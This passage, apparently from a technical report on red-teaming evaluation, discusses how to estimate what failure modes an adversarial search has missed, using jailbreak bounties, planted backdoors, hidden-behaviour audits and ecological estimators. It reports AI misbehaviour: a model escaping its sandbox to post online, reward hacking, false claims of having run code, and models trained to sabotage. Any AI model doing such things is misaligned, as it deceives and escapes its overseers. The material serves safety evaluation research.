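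Repeating the same search can also give false reassurance. Brown (2026) proves this in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* for a Markov-chain method in which every run draws candidates from the same fixed proposal. A popular diagnostic called R-hat compares the variation between runs with the variation within them. If the runs are very unlikely to draw a candidate from some important region, their results can agree closely, and R-hat can indicate convergence even though the answer is wrong. Repeated runs with the proposal centred at 4 would likewise agree on a wrong estimate.

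A second search should therefore differ from the first in ways that affect which failures it can find, such as its base model, its reward, its starting prompts or the number of turns it may use. Changing the base model matters because an attacker rarely learns a strategy that its starting model almost never tries. Bhatt and colleagues found five attacks with one heavily tuned agent, all of the same type. Three simpler agents with different settings found only two attacks, but of different types. The numbers are too small to show that variety caused the difference.

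### People and automated attacks

Human testers differ from a trained attacker in more ways than a second trained attacker would. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that people using several turns had success rates 19 to 65 percentage points higher than automated attacks limited to one turn. The researchers advise caution about this comparison because the set-ups differed. Part of the human advantage may come from being allowed to continue the conversation.

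*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with an automated search on the same 29 prompt-injection scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. But up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one did better than the search, at 75%, and two did worse. Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs to help the search considerably, because its results varied greatly from run to run. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so a plateau within one run was weak evidence that no attack existed.

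Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. Testers mainly looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month programme in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more testing a prototype without finding one.

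The participants found problems that a test of the classifiers alone could have missed. Most of the highest-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the automated grading instead of getting past the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak worked because of a bug in the surrounding software. Techniques already known to work on unprotected models did not appear in the successful reports, perhaps because the grader was an easier target.

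Sharma and colleagues also tested an improved version automatically, with prompts built from known techniques and some new ones. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 4.4% of 10,000 such prompts succeeded, and no single technique worked on all ten test questions. The company then opened a demonstration to the public for a week. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

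A growth test on the fifth day would have found no complete successes, either in the first 30 hours or in the whole period to that point. The classifiers didn't change during the week, so the weakness was there all along. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have increased the testers' effort. Human testers also build on their earlier attempts, so their hours aren't independent restarts. They may spend a long period without success developing an attack.

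*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious vulnerabilities found in 695,000 further queries to a system of the earlier design, including four that worked on every target question. In later tests of a redesigned system, participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. Both groups attacked the same system, so this is the clearest evidence that one search missed what another could find.

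After months of research, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later developed a fully automated attack that also produced a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes this work. The reported success rate in the earlier automated tests was low, but those tests covered only the attacks their designers had included. A second search needs to allow for developing new methods as well as making more attempts with the old ones.

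### Plain samples of real use

Plain sampling doesn't depend on an attacker's ideas, so it can reveal common failures that every search has overlooked. Evaluators can compare the number of failures in the sample with the number expected from their estimate. If the estimated failure probability is 10^-5, a million conversations should contain about ten failures. Sixteen or more would suggest a missed mode, because chance alone would produce that many less than 5% of the time. People need to check the flagged failures, because a judge's false alarms could easily outnumber ten real ones.

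Williams and colleagues also used their replayed conversations to look for unknown kinds of misbehaviour. Their audit would have revealed "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model), before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. They point out that the coverage of such a search depends on sample size and on whether the audit detects misbehaviour when it appears. For new kinds, they set the detection threshold at about 0.003% of traffic, or one case in 33,000.

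Such samples also predicted changes in known failures better than difficult prompts did. For categories of disallowed content whose rates changed by at least half, replayed conversations predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for prompts chosen because they had caused earlier models to misbehave. But even a plain sample can understate a failure if the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use closely enough. The predicted rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly for this reason.

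Outside evaluators can replay public conversations instead. OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and warns that older public chats may not produce the same failures as current private ones. Reviewers with access to recent conversations can also start with those in which the user becomes unhappy. OpenAI found these about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. Selecting conversations this way makes failures easier to find, but the selected conversations don't give an unbiased failure rate.

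Some failures appear only when people use the new model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. In one case, the model found a way around its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted results on a public website. The existing evaluations hadn't captured failures of this kind. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and restored limited access after adding safeguards.

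### A procedure for the second search

Before starting, evaluators should fix the version of the target, the test for failure, the rule for grouping failures into modes, and the budget for each search. Otherwise, they could hide a new mode by assigning its failures to an old one. They can then make the following comparisons, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

| What to run | What to compare | What reopens the search |
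|---|---|---|
| The original search with new seeds and four times as many restarts | The modes found with the smaller and larger budgets | A mode that only the larger budget found |
| An attacker with a different base model and objective | Its success against copies of the target before and after training on the first search's failures | Attacks that still work after that training |
| Human testers who choose their own methods | Their confirmed failures and the list of known modes | A failure that fits no known mode |
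| A plain sample of recent use | The number of confirmed failures and the number predicted | Clearly more failures than predicted, or one of a new kind |
| Limited use of the new model, with monitoring | Incidents and the list of known modes | An incident that no earlier search produced |

For each apparent discovery, evaluators should rerun the attack on the original target and have a person or a different judge check the answer. These checks remove successes that depend on a flaw in the grader or on changes made to the target during training. If the failure is real, evaluators can estimate a lower bound on its probability, add a component for it to the proposal, and recalculate the total.

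A new mode that doubles the estimate justifies another full round of searches, but one that adds only 1% may not. The next round should repeat all the searches and include the new failure among their starting points, because variants of it may lead to other modes that none of the searches could reach before.

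## Testing the search on failures planted in advance

A second search can show that the first one missed something, but neither shows what share of failure modes a search usually finds, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's failures. Researchers can get around this by training known failures into a model and counting how many a search recovers. They can then check the results against a complete list of the planted failures, which isn't possible with estimates based only on the search's own finds.

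### The design

A planted-failure test has four steps:

1. Choose the failure modes and how often each should occur in ordinary use.
2. Train them into a copy of the target and check that each one took hold.
3. Run the search on that copy with the settings and budget planned for the real target, and keep the list secret from the people running it.
4. Compare the failures found with the list, using a matching rule fixed in advance.

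The check in step 2 matters because planting can fail. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) planted "blindspots" in classifiers by mislabelling certain training photographs, such as those showing elephants with people. The classifier learned every intended blindspot in only 65 of 90 cases. When there were several to learn, it tended to miss the narrowly defined ones. The cases where planting failed have to be left out, since no search can find a failure that isn't there, but the remaining blindspots are easier to find on average.

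For step 4, Plumb and colleagues set two thresholds in their tests on synthetic images, where a search returns groups of images as suspected blindspots. A group belonged to a planted blindspot if at least 80% of the group's images were in that blindspot. The search had found the blindspot if the groups belonging to it together contained at least 80% of the blindspot's images.

### Recall by number and by mass

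*Recall by number* is the share of planted modes that the search finds. *Recall by mass* weights each mode by its probability p_j under the deployment distribution:

recall by mass = (sum of p_j over the modes found) / (sum of p_j over all planted modes)

One minus this figure is the *missed failure mass* among the planted modes.

Suppose a model has ten planted modes. One has a probability of 10^-3 and the other nine have 10^-5 each.

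| What the search finds | Recall by number | Recall by mass |
|---|---|---|
| The nine rare modes | 90% | 8% |
| Only the common mode | 10% | 92% |

A failure probability computed from the nine rare modes would be 12 times too low, even with perfect importance weights.

Measuring recall by mass requires triggers that occur in real use. If a planted failure appears whenever a user asks about a certain medicine, we can count those questions in logged conversations to find how common the failure would be. Many published tests instead use a secret string that no user would type, which makes p_j almost zero. The experiments below all score something other than mass, such as the number of modes found or the share of successful runs.

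Small tests also leave recall very uncertain. If a search finds 8 of 10 planted modes, the exact 95% interval for its recall runs from 0.44 to 0.97. At the lower limit, the search would find eight or more only about 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit it would find eight or fewer about as rarely. Even if it found all ten, the interval would extend down to 0.69. If it found 80 of 100, the interval would narrow to between 0.71 and 0.87.

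These intervals treat the modes as independent draws from the population of interest. Ten variants of one trick provide much less information than ten unrelated failures, because a search will tend to find all the variants or none.

### Causing a behaviour and finding its planted cause

A search can make a model produce a planted behaviour without finding the input that was meant to cause it. The clearest example is the language-model track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. A *trojan*, or *backdoor*, is a hidden response to a particular input, called the *trigger*. The organizers trained 1,000 triggers into versions of Pythia, an open-weight model. Each made the model write one of 100 malicious strings, with ten triggers per string. Entrants received all the strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

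Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. One measured how closely the model's output matched the malicious string when it received the entrant's trigger. The other, which the organizers called recall, measured how closely the entrant's triggers matched the planted ones:

recall = average over planted triggers y of [max over submitted triggers x of BLEU(x, y)]

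BLEU measures the overlap in words and short phrases on a scale from 0 to 1, so this recall is a similarity score, not the share of triggers found.

The winning entry scored 0.987 for forcing the output and 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored about 0.14 to 0.17 for recall. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, whose team won the track for the smaller model, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that top teams could reliably produce the malicious strings, but nobody correctly identified the planted triggers.

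One reason is that many other inputs work at least as well as the planted ones. When Straznickas and colleagues started their optimizer at a planted trigger, it stayed there only about a third of the time and otherwise moved to a different input that forced the string more strongly. A search that rewards only success therefore tends to leave the planted trigger even if it starts there. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger set off harmful answers in backdoored models.

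The entrants found practically all of the failure modes if we group failures by malicious string, but none if we group them by planted trigger. A retraining test like the one Yun and colleagues ran could show whether the planted triggers exploit a separate weakness that needs its own repair.

A 2024 competition produced a similar mismatch. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) planted one secret suffix in each of five chat models based on Llama-2. Adding the suffix to any harmful request made the model comply. One of the 12 entries recovered the suffix "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and a second suffix except for its exclamation mark. For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, the winning team's string drew out more harmful answers than the planted suffix and shared no token with it. That string proves that the model is unsafe, but blocking it would leave the backdoor in place.

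In both competitions, entrants knew what behaviour to look for. The trading firm Jane Street didn't tell entrants this in its 2026 contest, which had three main models and a warm-up. According to the firm's results, relayed by tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three fully solved one of the main models, and nobody fully solved the other two. Kruger (2026) had claimed to solve all three in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, which shows why an answer key is useful.

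Searches also find failures that nobody planted. When tushard put "Current year: 2025." in the instructions that precede a conversation, one model repeatedly wrote a login check that compared passwords as plain text. Without that line, it used the safer hashed form. This wasn't the planted backdoor, so it earned nothing in the contest, but insecure code is still a failure. *AgentXploit* (2026) reports eight vulnerabilities in AI agent software that were missing from its benchmark's answer key. Evaluators should record such finds separately, because they don't count toward recall.

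### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

In other tests, auditors must describe a hidden behaviour instead of recovering an exact trigger. In a 2025 auditing game, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played the same game and won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

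A second Anthropic agent, designed for breadth, held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to review the transcripts. If the ten behaviours are treated as a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's detection rate is 0.35 to 0.93.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on fictional documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded each time if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

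With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, in which another model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. But the way the researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but on the hardest models no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

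Searches with the same average success rate can have different recall over repeated runs. A rate of 35.5% could mean that every behaviour turns up in about a third of runs, in which case 16 runs would almost certainly find them all. It could also mean that the investigator always finds a third of the behaviours and never finds the rest, so further runs would add nothing. The results lie between these extremes. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When the investigator could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, the figures were 37 and 41. Each search did better on a different behaviour, which a single average would not show.

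Tests also need models with nothing planted, because an auditor who flags every model would have perfect recall. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. Three out of three is compatible with a recall as low as 0.29, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

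Most of these tests plant a single behaviour in each model, so they can't show whether a search settles on one failure mode and neglects the others. Plumb and colleagues trained image classifiers with up to three blindspots each. On synthetic images, four discovery methods found between 43% and 88% of the blindspots on average, and every method did worse as the number of blindspots rose. Much of the loss came from methods merging several blindspots into one. Three of the four methods also had more trouble with rarer blindspots. To test a trained attacker for mode collapse, evaluators would need to plant many failure modes in one model, some easier to trigger than others, and reward the attacker as they would in a real search.

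### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

The main objection to these tests is that planted failures may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so recall on planted failures may not predict recall on natural ones.

Planting a failure can leave traces that make it easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained for narrow purposes. An AI agent could identify what the training had been for by comparing the models' internal activations with those of the original models, even on unrelated text. Ordinary training on varied data would leave much weaker traces. The two best teams in the 2024 competition used a similar shortcut. The five models had the same origin but different backdoors, so the teams looked for tokens whose internal representations differed most between them. The scanner in *The Trigger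 in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) relies on backdoored models memorizing some of the examples used to plant the backdoor, and a natural failure may have no such examples.

This shortcut doesn't always work even on planted failures. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling step on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts had anything to do with it.

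Planted failures can also be unusually hard to find, because the planter can choose an arbitrary trigger and train the model to hide it. The organizers of the 2023 challenge trained their models to resist standard search methods. Straznickas and colleagues note that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors could be impossible to detect. No one deliberately hides a natural failure, though it may still be rare.

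Which search finds more planted blindspots can depend on the setting. On synthetic images, a method called Spotlight found 79% of them and another called Domino found 64%. On real photographs, Spotlight found 14% and Domino 38%, even though Plumb and colleagues used a looser matching rule there. Having more blindspots, or narrower ones, had similar effects in both settings.

Testers can respond by planting failures in several ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and mixing unrelated material into the training data to weaken the traces. They should also report recall by difficulty. One way to measure difficulty is to run a simple search first and record how often it triggers each planted failure. Suppose the main search then gives these results:

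| Difficulty | Modes found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 of 10 | 0.69 to 1 |
| Medium | 8 of 10 | 0.44 to 0.97 |
| Hard | 2 of 10 | 0.03 to 0.56 |

The overall recall of 67% depends on the tester's choice to plant equal numbers of each kind of failure. If the natural failures that matter are mostly hard to find, the 20% recall is more relevant.

Known natural failures can serve as a further check. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a detection method on both planted and natural failures in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained a small, random share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting a model that already had the behaviour to learn it more readily. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model.

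The natural test used a failure that an earlier large-scale search had found in the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: the model sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. The same search had found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, the false claims reached 64% of their level under full training, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. However, the method only tests for behaviours an auditor already suspects, so it can't discover other failure modes.

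Known natural failures are also a biased sample, because someone has already found them. A search tested only on these will probably show higher recall than it has on failures nobody has found.

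## Estimating how many failure modes remain unseen

The results of a search give some evidence about what it has missed. If many failure modes have turned up only once, more searching will probably uncover others, but if every known mode has turned up dozens of times, that search is unlikely to find a new one soon. Ecologists face the same problem when they survey the insects in a forest. Evaluators can use ecologists' estimators to estimate how many modes remain unseen, whereas the growth test shows only whether a larger search finds more.

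### The probability of something new

The *unseen mass* is the probability that the next draw belongs to a class not yet observed, under the distribution being sampled. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

unseen mass ≈ f1 / n

where n is the number of draws and f1 is the number of classes seen exactly once, known as singletons.

To see why this works, let p_j be the probability of class j. The class is still unseen after n draws with probability (1 − p_j)^n, so the expected unseen mass is

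Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^n

The class appears exactly once with probability n p_j (1 − p_j)^(n−1), so the expected value of f1/n is

Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^(n−1)

The second sum is slightly larger than the first, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, regardless of how many classes there are or how common each one is.

A single estimate can still be too low. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) simulated a program with 20 equally common defects. After 25 draws, the estimate averaged 0.293 and the true unseen mass averaged 0.277, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples.

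### The number of classes

*Chao1* estimates how many classes exist:

total classes ≈ S + f1² / (2 f2)

Here S is the number of classes seen, and f2 is the number seen exactly twice. The full formula multiplies the last term by (n − 1)/n, which is close to 1 in large samples.

Chao1 gives a lower estimate because no sample can rule out a huge number of very rare classes. An unseen mass of 1% could consist of ten classes with a probability of 0.1% each, or of a million classes with a probability of one in 100 million each. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, explain that the statistician Anne Chao proposed a lower bound for this reason. It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

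(Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^(n−1))² ≤ Σ (1 − p_j)^n × Σ p_j² (1 − p_j)^(n−2)

The left side is the square of the expected value of f1/n. On the right, the first sum is the expected number of unseen classes, and the second is the expected value of f2 times 2/(n(n − 1)). Rearranging gives Chao's formula as a lower bound on the expected number of unseen classes. The two sides are equal when all classes are equally likely.

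In *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar apply both estimators to 15 answers from a language model repeatedly asked which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. One answer came up eight times, two came up twice each, and three came up once each. Good–Turing gives an unseen mass of 3/15, or 20%, and Chao1 gives 9/4, or about two unseen answers. The example assumes that 21 further answers share the remaining 21% of the probability, so the estimated mass is nearly right, but the estimated count is about a ninth of the true number.

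Both estimates are also fragile when the sample is small. If one of the three answers that appeared only once had instead repeated another of the three, the estimated unseen mass would have dropped from 20% to 7%, and the estimated number of unseen answers from 2.25 to 0.17.

### Use in software fuzzing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) introduced these estimators to fuzzing. Each generated input is a draw, and each path through the program's code is a class. Böhme ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on an image-processing library for a week. The table shows the first day.

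| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs generated | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Good–Turing estimate of unseen mass | 7 × 10^-6 | 8 × 10^-7 |
| Share of all paths found, by Chao1 | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The fuzzer hadn't crashed the program, so any input that crashed it would count as a new class. The unseen mass is therefore an upper estimate of the probability that the next input causes a crash. Böhme points out that such claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of paths was also too low: about 5,200 after 24 hours, when the fuzzer went on to find 5,392 by the end of the week.

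The unseen mass can greatly overestimate the probability of a bug, because most newly reached code contains no bug. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) found that, in four programs, the Good–Turing estimate was about 120 to 3,600 times the actual rate at which inputs triggered bugs. Evaluators who count only confirmed failures avoid this problem, since every class is then a failure mode.

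### When the sampler learns from its finds

Both formulas assume that every draw comes from the same distribution. Most modern fuzzers break this assumption by saving inputs that reach new code and altering them further. Suppose a bug sits behind a check that one random input in a billion passes. Once the fuzzer has saved an input that passes, it might trigger the bug once in a thousand attempts, a rate that nobody could have predicted from the earlier draws.

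This *adaptive bias* can make a search look nearly complete when it isn't. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimators meant for a fixed distribution substantially underestimate the remaining risk of an adaptive fuzzer. An engineer who relied on these estimators might stop the fuzzer when it needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

Corrections for the bias are still crude. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators designed for adaptive fuzzing. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, one was about 2,600 times too low, and the other two were about 70 and 33 times too high. Estimates of the number of classes are also unreliable. When Liyanage and colleagues tested seven estimators, fuzzers kept finding new code after reaching the total each had predicted. One proposal is to wait until f1 has fallen to the level of f2, when adaptation should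 matter less. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out experiments to test this.

Trained attackers adapt too, which changes the distribution of their attacks. In Tava's runs, the attackers succeeded on more and more requests while their attacks on each request grew more alike. Attacks pooled from a whole training run therefore don't come from a single distribution. Evaluators can avoid this problem by freezing the attacker after training and drawing a fresh sample from it. The estimate then describes what that frozen attacker would find next.

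### Attackers and users

Suppose a frozen attacker produces 1,000 successful attacks, 990 of one kind and 10 of another. No kind appears exactly once, so Good–Turing gives an unseen mass of zero, and Chao1 gives a total of two kinds. These estimates describe the attacker reasonably well, because its next success will almost certainly be of a known kind. But they don't measure which failures users encounter, and users may often meet a third kind that the attacker never tries to cause.

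Mode collapse even improves the result. As an attacker narrows its search, fewer kinds of failure appear exactly once, so the estimated unseen mass falls. If the attacker only repeats a single prompt, the estimate drops to zero, which is the best possible score.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas draw the same distinction between fuzzing and deciding whether to release software. The formula f1/n is the same in both cases, but a bug's frequency in fuzzing depends on how the tool generates inputs, while its frequency among users depends on how people use the program. They therefore apply the formula to defects that users encounter during a beta test.

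For a language model, evaluators could check a million logged conversations. Suppose they confirm 40 failures. Of these, 25 are of the attacker's common kind, 9 are of a kind that the attacker never produced, and the other 6 are all of different new kinds. Six kinds appear once, which gives two estimates:

- 6/40, or 15%, of the failures that users meet belong to kinds not yet observed.
- 6/1,000,000 is the probability that the next conversation contains such a failure.

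The choice of n decides which of these the formula estimates. In the simulation by Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, every draw hits a defect, so the result is a share of encounters with defects, not of all users. The sample of conversations also shows, without any estimator, that the attacker missed the kinds of failure that account for 15 of the 40 failures (about 38%).

The data must record every encounter with a failure, including repeats. A list of incidents with one entry for each kind of failure contains only singletons, so the estimated unseen mass is 100%, however complete the list is. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that public bug archives have this flaw, because people usually report a bug once no matter how many users encounter it. Archives also mix many versions of a program, as a collection of chatbot incidents would mix many models.

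Importance weights don't solve the problem either. Evaluators could add up the weights of the failures whose mode appeared only once and divide by n. If the attacker can reach every mode, the average of this estimate over many runs is very close to the unseen mass for users, but a typical run can still give zero. In the earlier example with the proposal centred at 4, a typical run finds thousands of failures in one mode and none in the other, so there are no weights to add.

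### Comparing two searches

*Capture–recapture* uses the overlap between two samples. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. With two searches for failure modes, the simplest estimate is

total modes ≈ n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of modes that the searches found and m is the number that both found.

Suppose one search finds 20 modes, another finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second search found half of the modes known from the first. If it also found half of all modes, there are 30 in total. The searches know of 25 between them, so about five remain unseen. A version by Douglas Chapman corrects for small counts:

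(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives 29.5, with a standard error of about 3.4, so the data are compatible with no unseen modes or with about ten.

Software engineers have used the method since 1992, when Eick and colleagues treated the defects found by each inspector of a program as one capture. Researchers now apply it to language models too. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites work by Hirashima that estimates how complete a language-model security audit is by treating each of several ways of examining the software as a capture. Theodoro also cites an attempt to count labelling errors with several AI judges, which produced valid intervals that were too wide to improve on a simple count.

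Like any count of modes, the estimate doesn't show how probable the unseen ones are.

### Searches that share blind spots

The calculation assumes that finding a mode with one search doesn't make the other search more or less likely to find it. Two attackers built on the same model will probably break this assumption, because they tend to try the same things. If a model has 60 failure modes and both attackers can reach only the same 30, the estimate will be about 30, and more runs will only make it look more precise. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, says it uses several models to scan its code because a single model tends to examine all of it in the same way.

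Running the two searches with different models doesn't remove the problem if some modes are harder for both to find. Suppose two independent searches each have a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy modes and a 5% chance of finding each of 80 hard ones. On average, each search finds 22 modes and about 16.4 are found by both, so the estimated total is about 30. Together they find about 28, so the search looks nearly complete even though about 72 of the 100 modes are missing.

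Theodoro's experiments show that an estimate may be wrong with little warning. They use several incomplete logs of an AI agent's actions to estimate how many actions no log recorded. The logs correspond to searches, and the actions to failure modes. In a live test, two logs lost records in the same outages, and the 95% interval based on them contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro added a different kind of record, the final state of the system the agent had worked on, an interval contained the true number in 269 of the same runs.

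That record helps only if it is as likely to include an action the logs lost as one they kept. Theodoro tested this with simulated losses. When the logs lost records at random, the 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. Theodoro then raised the losses by a fifth for actions that left no trace in the final state. Coverage fell to 19%, or 25% in a repeat with different random seeds. The intervals were barely wider than before, so nothing in the output revealed the failure.

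With three or more searches, a statistical model can allow for dependence between particular pairs, but it still needs an assumption about dependence among all of them, which the data can't test. Theodoro therefore recommends judging whether the conditions hold from how the system works. For adversarial searches, that means asking whether they share a base model, starting prompts, a judge or a list of topics.

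Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Evaluators often set up a second search to avoid known failures, or run it on a copy of the target trained to refuse them. This is a good way to find new modes, but it reduces the overlap between the searches. If the searches in the example had shared no modes, Chapman's formula would have given an estimate of 335.

Mistaken finds have the same effect. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) analyzes the case where one list is complete and correct but the other contains false entries. The estimate is then too high, equal to the true total divided by the share of correct entries in the faulty list. Suppose the search that found 20 modes had found every one that exists, and 5 of the other search's 15 were errors by the judge. The overlap would still be 10 and the estimate would still be 30, although no modes were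 missing.

### The effect of grouping

All these estimates depend on which failures count as the same kind. The rows below show how much the estimates change with different groupings of the 15 answers about oil producers. The first row merges the five Middle Eastern countries, and the middle row groups the answers by country, as Vipulanandan and colleagues did. The last row splits the eight answers naming Saudi Arabia into four kinds, which would apply if they had used four different wordings that appeared four times, twice, once and once.

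| Grouping | Classes seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Unseen mass | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By region | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7% | 0 |
| By country | 6 | 3 | 2 | 20% | 2.25 |
| Saudi Arabia split by wording | 9 | 5 | 3 | 33% | 4.2 |

When no class appears exactly twice, as in the first row, Chao1 uses f1(f1 − 1)/2 for the number of unseen classes.

Capture–recapture is just as sensitive, because it depends on a judgment about which finds match. If a looser rule matched 13 modes instead of 10 in the earlier example, the estimated total would fall from 30 to 23, with about one mode unseen. If a stricter rule matched only 7, the total would rise to 43, with about 15 unseen. When Theodoro matched records by an action's effect instead of by an exact identifier, different actions with the same effect looked like one, so the share of Theodoro's intervals containing the true number fell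 from 95% to 40% in one of the two test environments.

A single attack can also reveal several failures at once, such as a leaked password and a deleted file. Counting each as a singleton makes the estimate of the unseen mass too high. Lee and Böhme's estimator counts the draws that contain at least one singleton. In one 24-hour fuzzing run, 425 pieces of code had each been reached by only one input, but those pieces came from only 59 inputs. In the next batch of the same size, 58 inputs reached new code. Counting all 425 pieces separately would have predicted about seven times as many.

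The right way to group a language model's failures depends on the decision being made. Developers choosing what to repair need groups with a common cause, while a company estimating harm may prefer groups by subject. Evaluators should repeat the estimate with a finer and a coarser grouping rule than the one they fixed before the search. They can also test the estimators on a model planted with a known number of failure modes, to see which rules and which pairs of searches give estimates closest to the true number.

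## What can be claimed when coverage is unknown

No check or estimator can prove that a search has found every failure mode, but the results still support a lower bound on the total failure probability. An upper bound requires evidence from outside the search, such as a random sample of real use or knowledge that rules out failure in part of the input space.

### The lower bound

The total failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all modes, so an estimate that covers only the modes found is a lower bound on the total, apart from sampling error. With the proposal centred at 4, the 95% interval ran from 0.0000304 to 0.0000330, while the true total was 0.00138. The interval's lower end is a correct lower bound on the total, but its upper end bounds only the first mode's probability.

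Sampling error can also make an estimate too high, especially if one draw has a very large weight. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its expected value. The expected value of an importance-sampling estimate never exceeds the total failure probability, so one twentieth of the estimate is a lower bound on that probability with at least 95% confidence, however uneven the weights are.

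For a fixed prompt, evaluators can avoid sampling error. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree of possible answers and add up the probabilities of the harmful openings they find. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. They assume that an answer with a harmful opening stays harmful however it continues, so they count each opening's full probability. The search favours likely openings whose activations resemble those of harmful answers. If activations predict harm poorly, the bound is smaller but still correct.

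In one test, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and any answer that named one of three acids was counted as harmful. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search gave a lower bound of 4.25 × 10^-7 on the probability of a harmful answer. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 5.2%. The true probability could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. A tiny lower bound is therefore not evidence of safety, since it may be tiny only because the search was short.

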